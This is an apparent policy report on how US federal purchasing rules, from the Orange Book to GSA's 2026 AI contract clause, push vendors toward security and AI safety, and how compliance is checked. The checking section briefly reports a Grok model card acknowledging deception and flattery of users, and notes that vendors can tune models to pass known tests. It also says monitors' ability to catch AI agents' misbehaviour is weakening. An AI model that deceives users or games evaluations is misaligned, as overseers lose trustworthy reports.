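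Federal demand for security also grew more slowly than vendors had reason to hope. The market-research firm INPUT's *Federal Software and Related Services Market, 1991-1996* (1991) put federal software spending at $2.3 billion in 1991 and forecast growth of 11 per cent a year. INPUT's *Federal Computer Security Market, 1992-1997* (1992) forecast growth of only 5 per cent a year for unclassified security products and services, from a base of $609 million. At that rate, federal security spending would have reached about $700 million in 1995. INPUT's *Federal Computer Security Market 1995* (1995) gives $584 million, although the firm may have changed its definitions.

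### Why the highly secure products disappeared

Systems at B2 and above attracted few buyers. Digital Equipment, one of the largest computer makers, cancelled its highly secure system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy. Its founder, Steve Walker, had led the Defense Department's move towards rating commercial products. Honeywell's Multics earned a B2 rating in 1985, but by 1990 its owner was preparing to discontinue it.

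Building such a system took years, and only a small group of customers had a use for it. Suppose a vendor spends $50 million on a separate high-security product and earns a 40 per cent margin on sales. It needs $125 million in sales to break even. If the agencies that need the product buy only $60 million of it, the vendor loses $26 million, however strictly they enforce the standard.

Vendors could instead have built high security into their main product, but US export controls discouraged this, even though the government was itself asking for highly secure systems. It reviewed exports of B3 and A1 systems case by case, because such systems could hamper American spying. It had approved every application in the previous three years, about 15 a year, but vendors feared the delay and uncertainty. In the model, if complying costs 2 per cent of revenue and loses the vendor 5 per cent of its other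 sales, the threshold share rises from 5 to 9.5 per cent.

Mandatory controls were also awkward to use. In an experiment by the Naval Research Laboratory, an email system that strictly applied the standard security model was almost unusable. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's levels were for standalone computers, and customers were by then connecting their machines in networks. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them.

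In 2014 Lipner could find only one surviving highly secure system, a descendant of Honeywell's SCOMP. Some other operating systems still offered mandatory controls, but few customers appeared to use them outside specialised national-security work.

### What reached other customers

C2 had a wider effect. The NSA's centre completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. Most major vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so government and private customers got the same protections. Federal agencies found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Individual logins, file permissions and security logs are now common.

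The Orange Book probably wasn't the only cause. Vendors had created access-control programs for IBM mainframes in the 1970s and early 1980s because more people were sharing each machine. A market analyst cited by the National Research Council said most sales of these programs went to organisations that had to have security controls under federal or state regulations. Banks and other regulated firms might therefore have created demand for C2 features even without military buyers. When the council's committee interviewed vendors, some said the government led the market, while others said it influenced their customers more than it influenced them.

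Verdicts on the Orange Book became harsher with time. In 1991 the National Research Council called it a major step that was "currently molding the market", and suggested C2 and B1 as a temporary baseline for computers in general. Twenty-four years later, Lipner judged that its drawbacks probably outweighed its benefits, because the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built products. Lipner also left open whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway.

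It's also doubtful how much security the ratings provided. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, and rated products fared no better under attack than others. By then vendors that sold in Europe also had to pass a separate evaluation there. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both evaluations in 1999. Its American branch decided in 2014 that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't justify their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of particular features. Like the Energy Star computers that shipped with the sleep feature off, rated products could meet the standard without achieving its purpose.

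### A secure telephone with guaranteed orders

The NSA had more success in the same period with the STU-III, a telephone that encrypts conversations. The agency involved vendors in the design, and five competed. Three of them made products within three years of the contract award, although years of research had come first. The price of a secure line fell from more than $10,000 to about $2,000.

A secure telephone is useless unless the person at the other end has one too. In 1990 the Defense Department dealt with this by buying several thousand and lending most of them to its contractors. That gave vendors definite orders and each new customer more people to call. The makers of highly secure operating systems could only hope that agencies would buy.

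An AI buyer that guaranteed a minimum spend could likewise reserve it for the first two vendors whose models pass a demanding test. But the STU-III was a special product for a specific need, so its success is weak evidence that a buyer can get vendors to change what they sell to everyone.

### FedRAMP and CMMC

Later federal programmes have been harder for vendors to avoid. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) provides a common security check for cloud services. It began in 2011 as guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Tillipman recounts that authorisation soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and that Congress later wrote the programme into law.

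Agencies can rely on one authorisation instead of each repeating the security analysis. This makes complying more attractive to vendors, because sales to several small buyers can together cover the cost. Suppose an authorisation costs $2 million and each agency brings $1 million of sales at a 40 per cent margin. The vendor earns $400,000 from each agency and breaks even with five. If each agency required its own $2 million review, the vendor would lose $1.6 million on each.

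Amazon and Microsoft run separate government clouds, so some of the extra protection reaches only government customers. Other customers benefit more when a vendor secures one cloud for everybody. Cloud companies can choose either approach because they control where each customer's data goes.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took longer to take effect. It applies to the networks on which defence contractors keep sensitive government information, so it is a condition on the supplier rather than the product. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order on handling such information. Industry objections narrowed the programme and slowed it for years, and the Defense Department did not begin requiring contractors to hold a specified CMMC level in new contracts until November 2025.

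The Defense Department may provide nearly all of a shipbuilder's revenue but only a small share of a bolt maker's. If certification costs a supplier $200,000 and its margin is 10 per cent, it needs $2 million of defence sales to break even. A machine shop with $1 million of defence work would be better off giving that work up. Tillipman's observation that contractors rarely walk away is mainly about the largest firms, and it may not hold for small suppliers with other customers. A supplier that stays can also put its defence work on a separate network, in which case its other customers gain nothing.

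### Asking vendors to vouch for themselves

Software makers have faced a lighter requirement. After an executive order in May 2021, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use only software whose producer had signed a statement that it followed secure development practices. Producers normally signed without an outside test. In January 2026 the Office withdrew the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what assurance it needed, though agencies may still ask for the statement.

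A careful vendor can sign with little effort, but a careless one must either change its practices or make a false statement that could bring legal trouble. The effect therefore depends on how likely the careless vendor thinks an investigation is. The requirement lasted less than four years, which gave vendors little reason to make an expensive change they wouldn't have made anyway.

### Section 508 and accessibility

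Tillipman's main example of spillover is Section 508, the accessibility law for federal technology purchases. The explanation that one accessible product cost vendors less than two versions is plausible, but Tillipman offers no product or sales data to support it. Vendors had other reasons to make software accessible, including disability-discrimination law and customers who valued features such as captions and keyboard control. A good test, modeled on Simcoe and Toffel's study of green buildings, would check whether products sold to agencies became accessible sooner than similar products that weren't. Without such a comparison, Section 508 helps explain how spillover can work but is weaker evidence of how much change a buyer can cause.

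Accessibility failures are easier for users to notice than security failures. A blind employee who can't use a program with screen-reading software will discover the problem almost at once, and the law lets people with disabilities complain about the agency that bought it. A customer may use an insecure program for years without noticing the flaw. A buyer can therefore rely less on official testers when its own staff can see whether the product meets the standard.

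### Comparing the cases

Tillipman gives no buyer shares, compliance costs or numbers of certified suppliers for FedRAMP, CMMC or Section 508. These cases help explain how a requirement spreads, but they can't show how large a buyer must be for its requirement to spread.

| Case | Buyer share | Compliance cost | Enforcement | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, C2 | Very roughly 2.5–5% of a large vendor's revenue | No total known; new features and documents | Patchy; agencies dropped or ignored it | Wide, though regulation of banks and others may have helped |
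| Orange Book, B2 and above | Smaller; mainly users of classified data | High; often a new design, plus export reviews | Little firm demand | Very little |
| STU-III telephone | Unknown; thousands of units ordered | Unknown | Direct orders | Reached defence contractors through loans |
| FedRAMP | Unknown; varies by vendor | Unknown; one authorisation can serve many agencies | Strong; a practical condition of sale, later in law | Limited where vendors run a separate government cloud |
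| CMMC | Nearly all of some suppliers' revenue, little of others' | Unknown; partly fixed | Contract clause that specifies a level | Depends on whether the supplier secures its whole network |
| Software attestation | Unknown | Low for vendors that already comply | Vendor's own statement; no longer government-wide | Not measured |
| Section 508 | Unknown | Less than keeping two versions, according to Tillipman | Law, plus complaints from users | Wide, according to Tillipman; not independently measured |

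The Orange Book's lower and higher ratings make the most useful comparison because the buyer, the period and the evaluators were the same. C2 spread even though agencies enforced it badly, because its features were fairly easy to add and many private customers had a use for them. Systems rated B2 and above needed far more work, and private customers didn't want what they offered. A somewhat larger federal share probably would not have saved them. This fits the model's sensitivity to lost private sales.

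FedRAMP had a different advantage, which was strong enforcement. A cloud vendor without authorisation struggles to sell to any agency, whereas an agency in 1989 could buy an unrated computer with little consequence. This enforcement made government customers safer, but it didn't guarantee any benefit to the rest of the market, because vendors could afford to build a separate product for the government.

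Weak enforcement would matter a good deal for AI, where the government's share is already small. If agencies applied an AI standard as unevenly as the 1989 sample suggests they applied security standards, only about $217 million of the $500 million that Anthropic expected from the public sector in 2026 would depend on compliance. The government could more than double its influence over the company without spending more if every agency refused models that don't meet the standard.

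## Writing the requirements: what US federal rules ask of AI vendors

An agency can refuse an unsafe model only if someone has written a condition that the model fails. US federal conditions on AI mostly begin as memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which agencies then turn into contract clauses. The rules in force in December 2026 mainly require documents, protection of government data and political neutrality from vendors. They contain little that would make a model safer for anyone other than the government.

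### Keeping the freedom to leave

OMB's general memorandum on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, April 2025), tells agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, for instance by making sure they can move their data to another system. It also tells them to prefer American AI and to stop vendors from training commercial models on government data without permission.

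The first public draft of GSA's own AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), shows how detailed portability terms can be. It would have required vendors to provide tools for exporting conversation histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases in open formats, with exports complete enough for the agency to rebuild them elsewhere. Before retiring a model, a vendor would also have had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try the replacement alongside the old one for 30 days.

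A portability term sets a minimum requirement for the contract and file formats, but it doesn't apply to the AI model itself. It favours vendors whose products are easy to leave. More importantly, it strengthens the agency's other conditions, because a buyer that can't leave has little leverage. If better portability let an agency with 10 per cent of the market move 60 per cent of its spending instead of 30, its effective share would double from 3 to 6 per cent, above the 5 per cent threshold in the model's starting case. Switching could still be difficult even with exports, because staff may have spent months working out which instructions suit one AI model and would have to start again with the next.

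### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". That December, OMB's director issued guidance requiring agencies to write the principles into every new solicitation or order for an LLM (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, M-26-04).

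"Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Under the second exception, a developer could arguably keep such judgments in its instructions to the model if it published those instructions.

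The memo covers any LLM that an agency buys, whatever the agency plans to do with it. It exempts national-security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. This exemption could be large, since the Defense Department holds nearly 99 per cent of the potential value of federal AI contracts. Its size depends on how many of those contracts involve systems that meet the legal definition of a national-security system. Agencies also don't have to apply the memo to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration.

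Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

### What vendors must disclose

Agencies must request at least four things from anyone selling them an LLM:

- an acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, known risks and test scores
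- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough.

A large developer normally has all of these documents already. If a vendor had to spend $100,000 a year on them, it would recover the cost from $250,000 of sales at a 40 per cent margin. Almost any buyer is therefore large enough to get them, but asking for them changes little because most vendors already have them. An acceptable-use policy would also meet the requirement even if it permitted nearly everything.

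An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, as a public-facing chatbot might. It can request the standing instructions that guide the model's answers, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. One such test uses prompt pairs to ask the same question about, say, a politician from each party, then compares the answers. The list also includes red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but only as a way to find bias.

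Agencies may also ask whether a vendor changed its model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, including the European Union and apparently US states. The memo attaches no penalty to the answer, but a footnote lets agencies consider vendors' disclosures when they score bids, provided they announce this in the solicitation. Each agency could therefore choose to raise a vendor's score for thorough testing or lower it for having adapted its model to another government's safety law.

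The memo also tells agencies to label the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. This supports ending a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, so one slanted answer shouldn't be enough to end it. The label may also matter under the False Claims Act, which punishes false statements that are material to a payment. A reseller that vouches for a model's neutrality takes on some of that risk even though it had no part in training the model. Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can disclose or change depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

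### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing officers dated 8 May, turns the memo into a contract clause. The clause applies when AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying.

In the process, the department made the neutrality rule stricter. M-26-04 forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding ideological judgments, whereas the clause requires the contractor to ensure that, unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the system's answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A contractor could therefore comply with the memo and still breach the clause by accident. Neutrality can also conflict with truthfulness, since truthfully answering that astronauts landed on the Moon disadvantages the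 viewpoint that they didn't.

Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, fix any material bias the government finds at no extra charge, and check every year that the system still complies. The department has a standing right to ask about the red teaming and adversarial testing done before deployment, whereas OMB left agencies to request such disclosures when needed. Contractors must also give advance notice of material changes to safety policies that are likely to affect the government's outputs. These terms come closer to regulating safety than anything OMB required.

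If a contractor breaches the clause, the department sends a notice and sets a deadline for correcting the problem. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend particular AI functions, terminate the contract or record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation. Agencies often consider past performance when they choose between later bids, so a recorded failure to meet a minimum requirement in one contract can count against the contractor when it bids for another.

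The letter also says solicitations should include criteria for distinguishing bidders by how well they handle responsible AI and risk. Solicitations should set minimum levels of accuracy, and systems must be tested for accuracy, bias, security flaws and robustness before anyone uses them. The letter assigns no points to the criteria, so an officer could give them real weight or almost none.

The clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Suppose an engineering firm working for the department buys a document tool from a software company, which pays a model developer $200,000 a year for access. At a 40 per cent margin, the developer earns $80,000. If annual checks, notices and free corrections would cost it $500,000, it will refuse to sign. With ten such customers it would earn $800,000 and could afford to accept, if they all had the same requirements. A developer will accept a flow-down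 clause only if enough business depends on it, which is less likely when each agency writes its own version.

The department excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. It said it did this because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and it promised further guidance.

### GSA's first draft

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 matters more than any single department's because agencies across the government buy through GSA's contracts. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) traces it to a version that circulated in January 2026. GSA published a draft on 6 March.

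That draft would have licensed the government to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract, alongside the ban on refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* notes that Anthropic had objected to the same licence condition in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The draft ban would have favoured vendors that train safeguards into their models over those that add them as separate filters, because GSA specified that it did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose two vendors don't want their models to help track individuals. One trains its model to refuse, while the other blocks such requests with a separate filter. The second vendor would have had to switch off its filter for the government,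 but the first could have argued that it had nothing to change.

Under the draft, agencies and contractors could also have agreed to revise or remove the licence and the refusal ban in individual orders. They could not have revised the political-neutrality terms or the requirement to use only American AI, which prohibited even components developed by non-US entities. Read literally, that would have excluded an American model with one foreign-made AI component. The requirement went further than M-25-22, which had asked agencies only to prefer American AI.

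### From the June revision to the final text

GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June. According to the comparison in Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft limited the licence to the purposes of the contract and the features that the vendor sold commercially. It no longer required contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. It also dropped the refusal ban, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

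*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) identifies political neutrality as the one area in which the June draft was stricter than the March draft. In March, GSA had asked for "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. In June, it required contractors to ensure that developers followed them. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) also notes a ban on embedding ideology through training data, fine-tuning or standing instructions. However, GSA removed the first draft's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma.

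GSA announced the final text of its AI contract clause on 28 September. It issued the clause as a class deviation, so contracting officers could use it immediately, and the clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes much of the new wording, and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains the definitions and scope.

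| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | An LLM processes government data; common commercial products exempt | The government buys a product with an LLM as a material feature, including office tools |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-run models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models or open-source components |
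| Political content | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Contractors must ensure that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Who else must comply | Contractor answers for any AI provider | Four types of supplier, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
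| Removal costs after termination | Contractor pays, with no cap | Capped, and only after notice and a failure to fix | Capped at 25% of the order |

The government kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. If asked, contractors must still provide documents about their testing for the "unbiased AI principles," although the clause no longer lists those principles.

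### Who objected, and what changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the draft, including its neutrality terms and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that firms that build systems around other companies' models can't guarantee that a model is neutral or force its developer to disclose how it works. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, so a firm that uses them may have no contract with the developer to which the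 clause could be added.

Several requests closely resemble the final wording. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require no more than commercially reasonable efforts on neutrality, and the final text requires "reasonable efforts". Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on the data, not on who made the model, which is roughly how the flow-down now works. GSA also adopted a test very like the one Tillipman proposed for deciding which records reveal how the government works. The clause now protects information that exists because the government used the AI, if it would let someone infer the government's nonpublic activities, even if no single record would do so alone.

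The resemblance doesn't prove any one comment caused a change, since many commenters asked for similar things. GSA conceded most on terms that vendors couldn't carry out, and kept the rights that cost the government nothing to hold, such as testing and suspension.

Some vendors did not get what they wanted. The March draft had let the government keep its test questions secret, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to disclose them in advance. Vendors would then know what compliance costs, but they could also prepare only for those questions.

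Civil-society groups had focused on the neutrality principles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) signed a joint letter against them. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT expects the reduced version to do much less harm, but thinks officials could still interpret "objectivity" to suit a political agenda. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supports testing for bias but objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because people could read it very differently. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks some terms could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

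McSherry's objection also applies to vendor selection. A vendor can't calculate the cost of meeting a condition it can't interpret. The vendors most comfortable with a vague political term will be those that expect current officials to like their product. A change of administration could reverse that advantage even if the clause stayed the same.

### What the final clause can change

The term most relevant to safety stayed in every published draft and drew little attention. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes its outputs less truthful. The contractor may still make the change, but the notice, together with the right to suspend use at any time, gives an agency a real chance to stop using a model that has become less safe.

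To give such a notice, a vendor has to compare each new version with the last. If it releases twelve updates a year and each comparison costs $50,000, the annual total is $600,000, which equals the profit on $1.5 million of sales at a 40 per cent margin. Most large vendors should find that worthwhile. A vendor that sells the same version to everyone will also learn about weakened safeguards that affect its private customers, although the clause doesn't require it to tell them.

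The edits that made the clause workable also made it less likely to apply to a model's developer. The final definition of a subcontractor is a firm that handles government data. If an integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never handles the data and apparently has no obligations. The integrator must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours. It can add a filter or choose another model, but it can't change how the developer trains the original, so any improvement will probably be limited to the government's version.

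The liability cap is hardest on vendors with low margins. On an $8 million order, a contractor that failed to comply could owe up to $2 million for removing the system. A developer selling directly at a 40 per cent margin would earn $3.2 million on the full order, while a reseller keeping 10 per cent would earn $800,000. For the reseller, one such termination could therefore equal the profit on two and a half orders. Resellers with many contracts can absorb that loss more easily than small ones, whatever the quality of the models they sell.

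GSA planned to add the clause to its shared catalogue in an update scheduled for 6 November. Officers may also add it to existing contracts. Because it is a class deviation, it stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. That rulemaking will include another round of comments, so the wording may change.

### Voluntary testing and the power to end contracts

A June 2026 executive order provides for testing models before their release, which the purchasing rules do not. Participation is voluntary, so the order creates neither a minimum requirement for vendors nor a way to distinguish between their bids. Tillipman argues that preferences tend to become minimum requirements, which suggests how this could change. Agencies could first award points for tested models and later require testing, and main contractors might insist on it to protect themselves.

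Such a condition would reach further than the others because a vendor would have to submit the model before selling it to anybody. The main cost might be delay. Suppose a vendor waits for one test a year and loses 5 per cent of its daily revenue for each day it waits. For a company with $68 billion of annual revenue and a 40 per cent margin, that is about $3.7 million of profit a day. If its public-sector sales are $500 million, they bring in $200 million of profit, so the vendor should accept a delay of up to 54 days to keep them. A government that provides less than 1 per cent of the vendor's revenue could therefore plausibly demand a test lasting a few weeks.

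Agencies would still have to decide whether a vendor must pass the test or only take it. If vendors only have to take it, the requirement favors those willing to cooperate, and a vendor with a dangerous model could meet it.

Another presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, deals with ending contracts. The threat of termination encourages compliance only if complying protects the vendor from losing the contract. Suppose a vendor can spend $1 million to meet a standard and keep $5 million of sales, which earn it $2 million before that expense. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the government will end the contract anyway, for reasons unrelated to the standard, its expected profit from those sales falls to $800,000, less than the $1 million it would spend. An agency that wants vendors to spend money on safeguards should therefore limit its freedom to end contracts for other reasons, at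 least until the vendors have recovered the cost.

### The requirements by purpose

The table groups the main requirements by what vendors must do. The preference for American AI fits none of the groups because it concerns where a vendor is based and who controls it.

| Purpose | Requirement | Source | Floor or discriminator | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Seven days' notice of weakened safeguards | GSA final clause | Floor | Each new version, but only through a notice |
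| Safety | Tests for accuracy, security and robustness before use | Energy Department letter | Floor | The system the department uses |
| Safety | Testing before release | June 2026 order | Neither, while voluntary | The model sold to everyone |
| Cooperation | Four basic disclosures | M-26-04 | Floor; agencies may also score them | Documents |
| Cooperation | Further disclosures on training, filters and tests | M-26-04 | Either, as the agency chooses | Documents |
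| Cooperation | Automated government tests | GSA final clause | Floor | The system the government uses |
| Cooperation | Ability to move data to another vendor | M-25-22 | Floor | Contract and file formats |
| Data protection | No commercial training on government data without permission | M-25-22 | Floor | The vendor's handling of data |
| Data protection | Protection of records that reveal how the government works | GSA final clause | Floor | Contractors and subcontractors that handle the data |
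| Political content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | M-26-04 and Energy Department clause | Floor | The model in principle; often only its instructions or filters |
| Political content | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | GSA final clause | Floor | Training and configuration, where the contractor controls them |
| Freedom of government use | Licence for any lawful purpose, with no refusals under vendor policy | GSA March draft; dropped in June | Floor, though negotiable in each order | Contract and filters, but not model weights |
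| Freedom of government use | Right to suspend use at any time | GSA final clause | Contract right, not a test for bidders | Contract |

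## Checking that a vendor meets the standard

Most federal requirements on AI vendors call for a document or a promise, and the agency still has to check whether the document is accurate or the promise is kept. How well it checks determines which vendors gain, because a buyer can reward only what it measures. Its money goes to vendors that score well, whether or not their products are safe.

### What an imperfect test selects for

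Suppose half the models on the market are safe in the sense the buyer cares about, and a test passes 95 per cent of safe models and 40 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, 95 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones pass, so about 70 per cent of the models that pass are safe (95 of 135). If the test instead passes 80 per cent of unsafe models, only about 54 per cent of those that pass are safe (95 of 175), which is little better than the 50 per cent chance of getting a safe model by picking at random.

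In general, if a share *p* of models is safe, and the test passes a share *a* of safe models and *b* of unsafe ones, then

safe share among models that pass = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The safe share of approved models depends a good deal on how many models are safe before testing. If only a fifth are, the better of the two tests raises the share to 37 per cent, so most approved models are still unsafe.

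A weak test also gives vendors less reason to improve. In the model's starting case, a buyer with a perfect test needs 5 per cent of the market to get every vendor to comply. If the buyer divides its whole budget among vendors that pass, an imperfect test raises that threshold to 5 / (1 − b/a) per cent, which is 8.6 per cent for the better test and about 32 per cent for the worse one.

Even a buyer above the threshold may get vendors that have learned to pass the test without making their models safe. Suppose a buyer has 10 per cent of the market and all vendors but one are already safe. At a 40 per cent margin, the last vendor can expect profit from this buyer equal to 4 per cent of its revenue if its model is safe, and 1.7 per cent if it isn't. Making the model safe costs 2 per cent of revenue, which leaves 2 per cent, so it is slightly more profitable. But if the vendor can spend 0.2 per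 cent on practising for the test, and practice raises an unsafe model's pass rate to 80 per cent, it keeps 3.2 per cent after that expense. If fresh questions limited the pass rate to 50 per cent, it would keep 1.9 per cent, slightly less than by making the model safe.

### Ways of checking

| Method | Cost to the buyer | Independence from the vendor | How a vendor can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
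| Vendor statements and model documentation | Very low | None | Publish only the flattering results |
| The buyer's own tests | Moderate for everyday tasks, high for dangerous capabilities | High, if the buyer has skilled staff | Learn the questions from earlier rounds |
| A central government tester | High in total, low per purchase | No vendor money, but often needs vendors' consent | Submit a version unlike the one on sale |
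| Accredited third parties | Low if the vendor pays, though prices may rise | Depends on who chooses and pays the assessor | Look for a lenient assessor, or retake the test |
| Monitoring after purchase | Continuous | Depends on who holds the records | Limit what the buyer can see |

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises M-26-04, the White House memo on unbiased AI, for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The general purchasing memo, M-25-22, calls for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. M-26-04 also sets no minimum level of detail for the model, system or data cards it requires. Hickok's example is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a card. In a later card, xAI acknowledged deception, flattery of users and political bias but gave no meaningful detail about remedies, and the card for Grok 4.1 didn't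 contain the word "bias". The AI industry also develops many of the benchmarks reported in such cards, and a company can tune its model to score well on them.

Self-evaluation has practical advantages, since the vendor knows how it trained the model and has usually tested it already, while agencies often lack the staff and equipment to repeat the work. If a required independent test costs $300,000, an agency that wants a $100,000 subscription will probably buy nothing or ignore the requirement. A vendor that lies also risks a case under the False Claims Act. Hickok replies that independent evaluation is worth the extra work because AI can contribute to wrongful arrests or cut people off from benefits. More than 20 public purchasing professionals whom Hickok interviewed agreed that evaluations should be independent, but who would pay remains unsettled. An agency could reasonably accept a vendor's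 statement for software that drafts emails and require an outside test for software that helps decide who gets a pension.

An agency can run its own tests on the exact product it will use, with the tasks its staff will give it. But a small test can easily miss rare failures. If a model answers 100 representative questions without a harmful answer, its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a month would give about 30,000 harmful answers. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the agency would need about 3,000 questions and no failures. The agency also has to keep replacing the questions, because a vendor that runs the model on its own servers may be able to read them.

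Most agencies can't test for dangerous capabilities because, as Tillipman notes, they typically lack the test environments and access to classified information about threats. They can rely on a central tester instead, much as they do with FedRAMP.

Several accredited third-party assessors can check more models than one government office, but a vendor that chooses its own assessor can try again after failing. If an unsafe model has a 40 per cent chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 78 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The share of passing models that are safe then falls from 70 to 56 per cent. The buyer can prevent most of this by assigning the assessor and requiring vendors to report every attempt.

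The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE. Agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict the centres' outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. According to the proposal, another assessor would add time and cost, but this would be manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The centres would still depend on the government, which matters if a requirement is political. MITRE is also one of the largest holders of federal AI contracts, so it may have its own interests in what agencies buy.

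*Monitoring after purchase.* Real use is harder for a vendor to stage than a test, and staff may notice problems that no tester thought of. Finding these problems can take a lot of work. Suppose 100 of a million answers a month are harmful, and an automatic monitor flags 90 per cent of those along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 10,100 answers to find 90 harmful ones, which at two minutes each would occupy two full-time employees.

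M-26-04 allows users' complaints to go only to the vendor. Hickok points out that the vendor then decides what to change, if anything, and the agency and other users may never learn of the problem. An agency can easily fix this by requiring a copy of every complaint. Monitoring AI agents is harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected.

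A check has little effect unless the buyer acts on a bad result. A coalition that included Hickok gave the White House budget office examples of Grok producing conspiracy theories and Holocaust-denial talking points, and argued that buying Grok broke the administration's own neutrality rule. As of March 2026, agencies were still expanding their use of Grok.

### The US government's central tester

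The US government's main civilian tester of advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. According to Tillipman, it has worked since 2024 under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that cover testing before and after a model's release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. By then CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. It averaged one or two a month, while the Orange Book's evaluation centre completed about five a year in 1990, although an assessment may involve much less work than an Orange Book rating did.

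In March 2026 CAISI also agreed to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform where agencies try and adopt AI models, so one result could inform purchases across the government. Tillipman mentions no rule that a model must pass a CAISI test to appear there, and Hickok quotes the government as saying that USAi has no guardrails beyond those of the model providers. So the arrangement gives agencies access to expertise but doesn't set a minimum requirement.

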